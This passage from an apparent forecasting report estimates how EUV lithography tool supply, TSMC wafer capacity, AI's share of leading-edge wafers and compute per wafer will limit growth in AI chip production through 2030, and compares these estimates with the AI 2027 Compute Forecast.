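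Tool speed is harder to judge. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. But ratings are based on a standard dose of light and an uninterrupted flow of wafers, and many production layers need a larger dose, which takes longer. Older tools are also slower.

Patel's speed looks roughly right when checked against TSMC's capacity. By the end of 2026, the company expects to process 180,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and nearly 100,000 at 2 nm, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). At 20 EUV exposures per wafer, that is 67 million exposures a year, enough to occupy 114 tools at Patel's speed. The world's 1.7 million 5 nm-class wafers a year would occupy about 35 more if each needs a dozen exposures. The total of roughly 150 is 40 to 47% of all installed tools. That share is plausible because TSMC makes about 90% of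 leading-edge logic, while memory makers and rival foundries own the other tools. If tools averaged 150 wafers an hour, TSMC would need only about a fifth of all those installed.

In the October results interview transcribed in *ASML Holding NV* (2026), finance chief Roger Dassen said that a faster tool, rated at 260 wafers an hour, would arrive in small quantities in 2027 and matter more from 2028. If every tool shipped from 2028 to 2030 were that model, it would make the average tool in 2030 only about 6% faster.

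Upgrades to installed tools can add capacity sooner because they need no new factory space. ASML's sales of service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, €400 million more than it had forecast, which Dassen attributed to demand for upgrades. Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026) calculates that raising 280 tools from 200 to 230 wafers an hour would add as much capacity as about 40 new machines. This arithmetic is correct, although the article makes mistakes elsewhere, such as giving half the actual size of the B200's dies. It also reports that a more powerful light source could raise speeds to 330 wafers an hour, but not in volume before 2029 or 2030.

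If upgrades and new models make the average tool 15 to 25% faster by 2030, the number of exposures will grow 1.26 to 1.31× a year. Some of that increase may go to additional EUV layers, especially in DRAM, so 1.2 to 1.3× a year is a reasonable range for growth in leading-edge wafers. High-NA tools will hardly change this range before 2030. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in the same interview that Samsung plans to use High-NA tools in volume production from 2028 and TSMC from around 2030.

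### Converting gigawatts into computing power

Gigawatts measure electricity rather than computing power, but two equations connect them:

**gigawatts per year = wafers per year × watts per wafer**

**FLOP/s produced per year = gigawatts per year × FLOP per joule**

A limit of 200 gigawatts a year would mean 66 to 80 million Rubin packages, which would provide as much dense FP8 computing power as 580 to 710 million H100s. By 2030, however, newer chips will do more work per joule, so the same limit will allow more computing power.

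The ceiling in gigawatts also changes with watts per wafer, sometimes in the opposite direction from compute. The lowest case for 2030 counts only gains from TSMC's processes. In that case, each wafer provides a third more compute than a Rubin wafer, while its chips draw a third less power. The tools that could have produced 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips would produce only 133 gigawatts of the new ones. But the new chips do twice as much work per joule, so they would provide as much compute as 267 gigawatts of Rubins.

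In the middle case, which adds modest design gains, power per wafer stays close to Rubin's and the ceiling remains about 200 gigawatts. Work per joule roughly doubles, so those 200 gigawatts do as much work as about 390 gigawatts of Rubins.

Operators can change the gigawatt figure without changing the supply of wafers. Running every Rubin rack in full-power mode instead of efficient mode would raise the electricity demand of a year's chips by about a fifth, but would increase their compute by much less.

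A forecast can start from gigawatts and multiply by FLOP per joule, or start from wafers and multiply by compute per wafer. Applying both multipliers counts the same improvement twice. Starting from wafers is safer when lithography is the limit, because an EUV tool prints the same layers whether the finished chip draws 500 watts or 1,000.

### TSMC's planned growth at 2 nm

TSMC expects its capacity for 2 nm and A16 to grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. This is compatible with a tool fleet growing about 20% a year, because the 70% covers only the newest processes, which start from a small base.

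Growth of 70% a year for two years would raise 2 nm-class capacity from about 100,000 wafers a month to 289,000. If 3 nm capacity stays at 180,000 wafers a month and 5 nm output stays at its 2024 level of roughly 142,000, total leading-edge capacity would rise from 422,000 to 611,000 wafers a month, or 20% a year.

TSMC is converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm, according to TechNode. Conversion shifts capacity from one node to the other and adds few wafers to the total. It may reduce the total, because a 3 nm wafer needs more EUV exposures than a 5 nm one. The wafer term should therefore use growth at a single node only if AI's share is also measured as a fraction of that node's wafers.

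ASML appears able to supply this expansion. Processing the additional 189,000 wafers a month would take about 77 tools at Patel's figure for tool speed, or 40% of the 195 that ASML hopes to ship in 2027 and 2028. For now, factory space is the tighter limit. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC needs to build more cleanrooms before it can install equipment, and will not fully meet demand for about two years. Patel likewise expects tools to become the main bottleneck only in 2028 or 2029.

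### AI's share of leading-edge wafers

Published estimates of AI's share range from 12% to 86%, mostly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Share | AI chips counted | Wafers in the denominator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | about 12% | Accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | All 3 to 5 nm wafers |
| Chiam and colleagues, 2026 | just under 60% | Accelerators, host processors and network chips | TSMC's 3 nm wafers |
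| Chiam and colleagues, 2027 | 86% | Accelerators, host processors and network chips | TSMC's 3 nm wafers |

In 2025, most AI accelerators came from the 5 nm family, while phone and PC chips used most of the 3 nm capacity. Epoch AI's total includes both processes. In 2026, Nvidia, Google and Amazon are moving accelerators to 3 nm as Apple starts to move its phone chips to 2 nm. AI's share of 3 nm wafers therefore rises much faster than its share of all leading-edge wafers.

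The companies counted differ as well. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the data leave out accelerators from Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and several others, so the 12% is slightly too low even for accelerators alone.

The two estimates can be put on the same basis with a rough conversion. If TSMC makes 1.8 million 3 nm wafers in 2026, AI's 60% share would be about 1.1 million. Accelerators on 5 nm processes might use another 400,000, as many as all accelerators used in 2025. If total leading-edge supply grows by a fifth to about 4 million wafers, AI chips of all kinds would use a little over a third of it. If host processors and network chips take the same share of AI wafers as they do in Rubin, accelerators alone would use about a quarter of the total supply.

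The accelerators' share would then have doubled in about 16 months, the interval between the midpoints of the two estimates. It can't keep doubling. Every 100 wafers of Rubin dies need another 75 to 110 for supporting chips, so Rubin accelerators could use only 48 to 57% of the supply even if phones and PCs received no leading-edge wafers. That limits the total rise from a starting share of 12% to four- or fivefold, rather than the eightfold rise that would be possible if accelerator dies could use every wafer. About half of the four- to fivefold rise has probably happened already.

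Other customers will also keep some wafers. According to Patel, TSMC prefers to allocate capacity to ordinary server processors over AI accelerators because it expects demand for server processors to be steadier. If accelerators' share of wafers grows 1.4× a year from one quarter, it will reach one half in 2028.

### Growth before and after the share runs out

Yearly growth in AI compute is the product of growth in wafers, growth in AI's share of them and growth in compute per wafer. The table's column headings give four rates of per-wafer growth: 1.07× with process gains only, 1.18× with modest design gains as well, 1.41× with a further halving of the number format's bit width by 2030, and 1.70× on the past best-format trend.

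| Wafer growth | AI's share of wafers | 1.07× per wafer | 1.18× per wafer | 1.41× per wafer | 1.70× per wafer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2× | grows 1.4× | 1.80× | 1.98× | 2.37× | 2.86× |
| 1.3× | grows 1.4× | 1.95× | 2.15× | 2.57× | 3.09× |
| 1.1× | constant | 1.18× | 1.30× | 1.55× | 1.87× |
| 1.2× | constant | 1.28× | 1.42× | 1.69× | 2.04× |
| 1.3× | constant | 1.39× | 1.53× | 1.83× | 2.21× |
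| 1.5× | constant | 1.61× | 1.77× | 2.12× | 2.55× |

With wafer supply growing 1.2× a year and compute per wafer growing 1.18×, AI compute production grows about 2.0× a year while AI's share of wafers is rising and 1.42× a year once that share levels off. At a constant share, wafer output would double over the four years to 2030, and the compute made from it would quadruple because compute per wafer would also about double.

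Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Compute per wafer would have to grow 2.1× a year to sustain the 2.5× pace if the wafer supply grows 1.2× a year and AI's share of it stays constant. It would then reach 19 times today's level by 2030, more than twice what the best-format trend gives.

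Most of the recent 2.5× annual growth in AI computing power came from using more wafers. Between the H100 and Blackwell, FP8 compute per wafer rose only 8 to 14% a year. If that was typical of the industry, the number of wafers used for accelerators must have grown 2.2 to 2.3× a year, which would account for about nine-tenths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. TSMC projects that demand for accelerator wafers will rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 1.8× a year. That would account for about two-thirds of the growth, though the projection covers a different period. Leading-edge output as a whole grew far more slowly, so most of the additional wafers came from AI's rising share of that output.

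Shipments of Google's chips grew in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the number of Broadcom-supplied TPUs shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled. More powerful chips thus contributed a factor of about 1.2, and some of that may come from extra silicon in each package.

The slowdown may not be steady. Epoch AI notes that the recent figures may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia has just begun shipping Rubin. A Rubin wafer provides 3.5 to 3.9 times as much FP8 compute as a Blackwell wafer. As Rubin takes over in 2027, growth measured in FP8 could rise above 2.5× for about a year before the limited supply of wafers lowers it.

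### The AI 2027 forecast and the installed stock

The widely used *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, divides growth in a similar way. It projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25× a year through 2027, with a factor of 1.35 from more efficient chips and 1.65 from making more of them. Efficiency here means performance per unit of die area, so it corresponds closely to compute per wafer.

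Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit production until 2027 and wafers to limit it afterwards, slowing production growth to about 1.25× a year. With chip efficiency still growing 1.35× a year, output of computing power would then grow about 1.7× a year. The 1.25× agrees well with the growth in EUV tools. The 1.35× matches the 16-bit trend since 2017 but is higher than the 1.18× that looks likely from now to 2030. Using 1.18× instead lowers the growth in output to about 1.5× a year.

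Production has so far exceeded the forecast. Dean projected AI chips with a combined area of 9 million H100 dies in 2025. The roughly 400,000 wafers in Epoch AI's estimate for that year would produce about 14 million H100 dies at the yields used for the H100.

Dean's forecast for Rubin was too high for 16-bit performance and too low by the US export-rule score, which is his general unit of compute. He expected 6 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, or 2.5 times the H100's performance per unit of die area, but Nvidia lists 4 petaFLOP/s, or 2.1 times. By the export-rule score, Rubin's FP8 performance per unit of area is 4.5 times the H100's.

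Dean's 2.25× applies to the installed stock (all AI chips in existence), while Patel's 200 gigawatts and Epoch AI's 2.5× apply to new chips. In Dean's table, companies produce the equivalent of 60 million H100s in 2027, which raises the stock from 40 million to 100 million. If production then stayed constant, the stock would still grow by 60% in 2028.

The stock therefore responds slowly when production slows. Suppose yearly output had always grown 2.5× and then switched abruptly to 1.42×, with no chips retired:

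| Year after the switch | Growth in yearly output | Growth in installed stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.42× | 1.85× |
| 2 | 1.42× | 1.65× |
| 3 | 1.42× | 1.56× |
| 4 | 1.42× | 1.51× |

AI developers care mainly about the stock, because it determines how much computing power is available at any moment. A lithography limit that began in 2028 would therefore take several years to affect them fully.

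Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* reports that the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, estimated in 2025 that global AI compute would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. That is the total stock, so it is compatible with a ceiling of 200 gigawatts of new chips a year. Europe 2031 expects slower growth than the 2025 estimate, mainly because of EUV bottlenecks, and says the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work will also predict a slower rise.

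### Hardware growth during rapid AI progress

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over much of AI research within a few years, which could abruptly speed up software progress. Chip production could not speed up nearly as fast, because a fab takes two to three years to build. If AI's share of wafers had stopped growing by then, the AI computing power produced each year would double about every two years, compared with every nine months now.

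AI could help design better chips, but factories would still have to make them. Dean assumes that automated research will raise the efficiency of the average AI chip made in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100, a gain of 9%. He expects companies to use most of their automated research on other problems.

A single developer could still expand quickly by increasing its share of the world's compute. Dean projects that the leading company's share will grow 1.5× a year, so its own compute will grow 3.4× a year while the world total grows 2.25×. This source of growth is limited, as is AI's share of wafers. Spare 7 nm capacity would add only a few percent to global output.

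The case for faster growth is that ASML has strong reasons to expand and keeps raising its plans. Patel estimates that the 3.5 tools needed to make the chips for a gigawatt of data-centre capacity cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs $50 billion. Even if ASML tripled its prices, the additional $2.4 billion would be less than 5% of the cost of that first gigawatt, and the tools would go on to make chips for many more. AI companies could therefore afford to fund new factories throughout ASML's supply chain.

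ASML expects to ship over 50% more EUV tools in 2026 than in 2025, and Fouquet said in October that the company was looking for ways to exceed its current plans, especially from 2028. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* reports the same from JPMorgan analysts who met Dassen. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

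ASML's record on such targets is mixed. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reported that ASML aimed for a capacity of 90 EUV tools a year by 2025, but Fouquet's growth figure implies that it shipped fewer than 44 that year. Weak demand may explain much of the shortfall, since SemiAnalysis doubted at the time that customers would want so many. Demand is no longer the problem, but suppliers such as Zeiss still need time to train specialists and build equipment.

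Even if ASML expanded production very quickly, the effect by 2030 would be limited. If it shipped 110 tools in 2028, 200 in 2029 and 300 in 2030, the fleet would reach about 1,035 tools, growing 1.3× a year from the end of 2025. If compute per wafer grew 1.18× a year and AI's share of wafers stayed constant, yearly AI compute would then grow 1.53× a year instead of 1.42×. For the fleet to grow 1.5× a year, ASML would have to ship about 550 tools a year from 2028 to 2030.

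Faster tools could change this more than extra tools could, because upgrades apply to the whole fleet at once. If ASML followed the last column of the fleet table and also doubled the real speed of the average tool by 2030, exposures would grow about 1.44× a year. That would require much larger speed gains than ASML's announced increase from 230 to 260 wafers an hour. TSMC would also need enough cleanrooms, packaging and memory to use the extra capacity.
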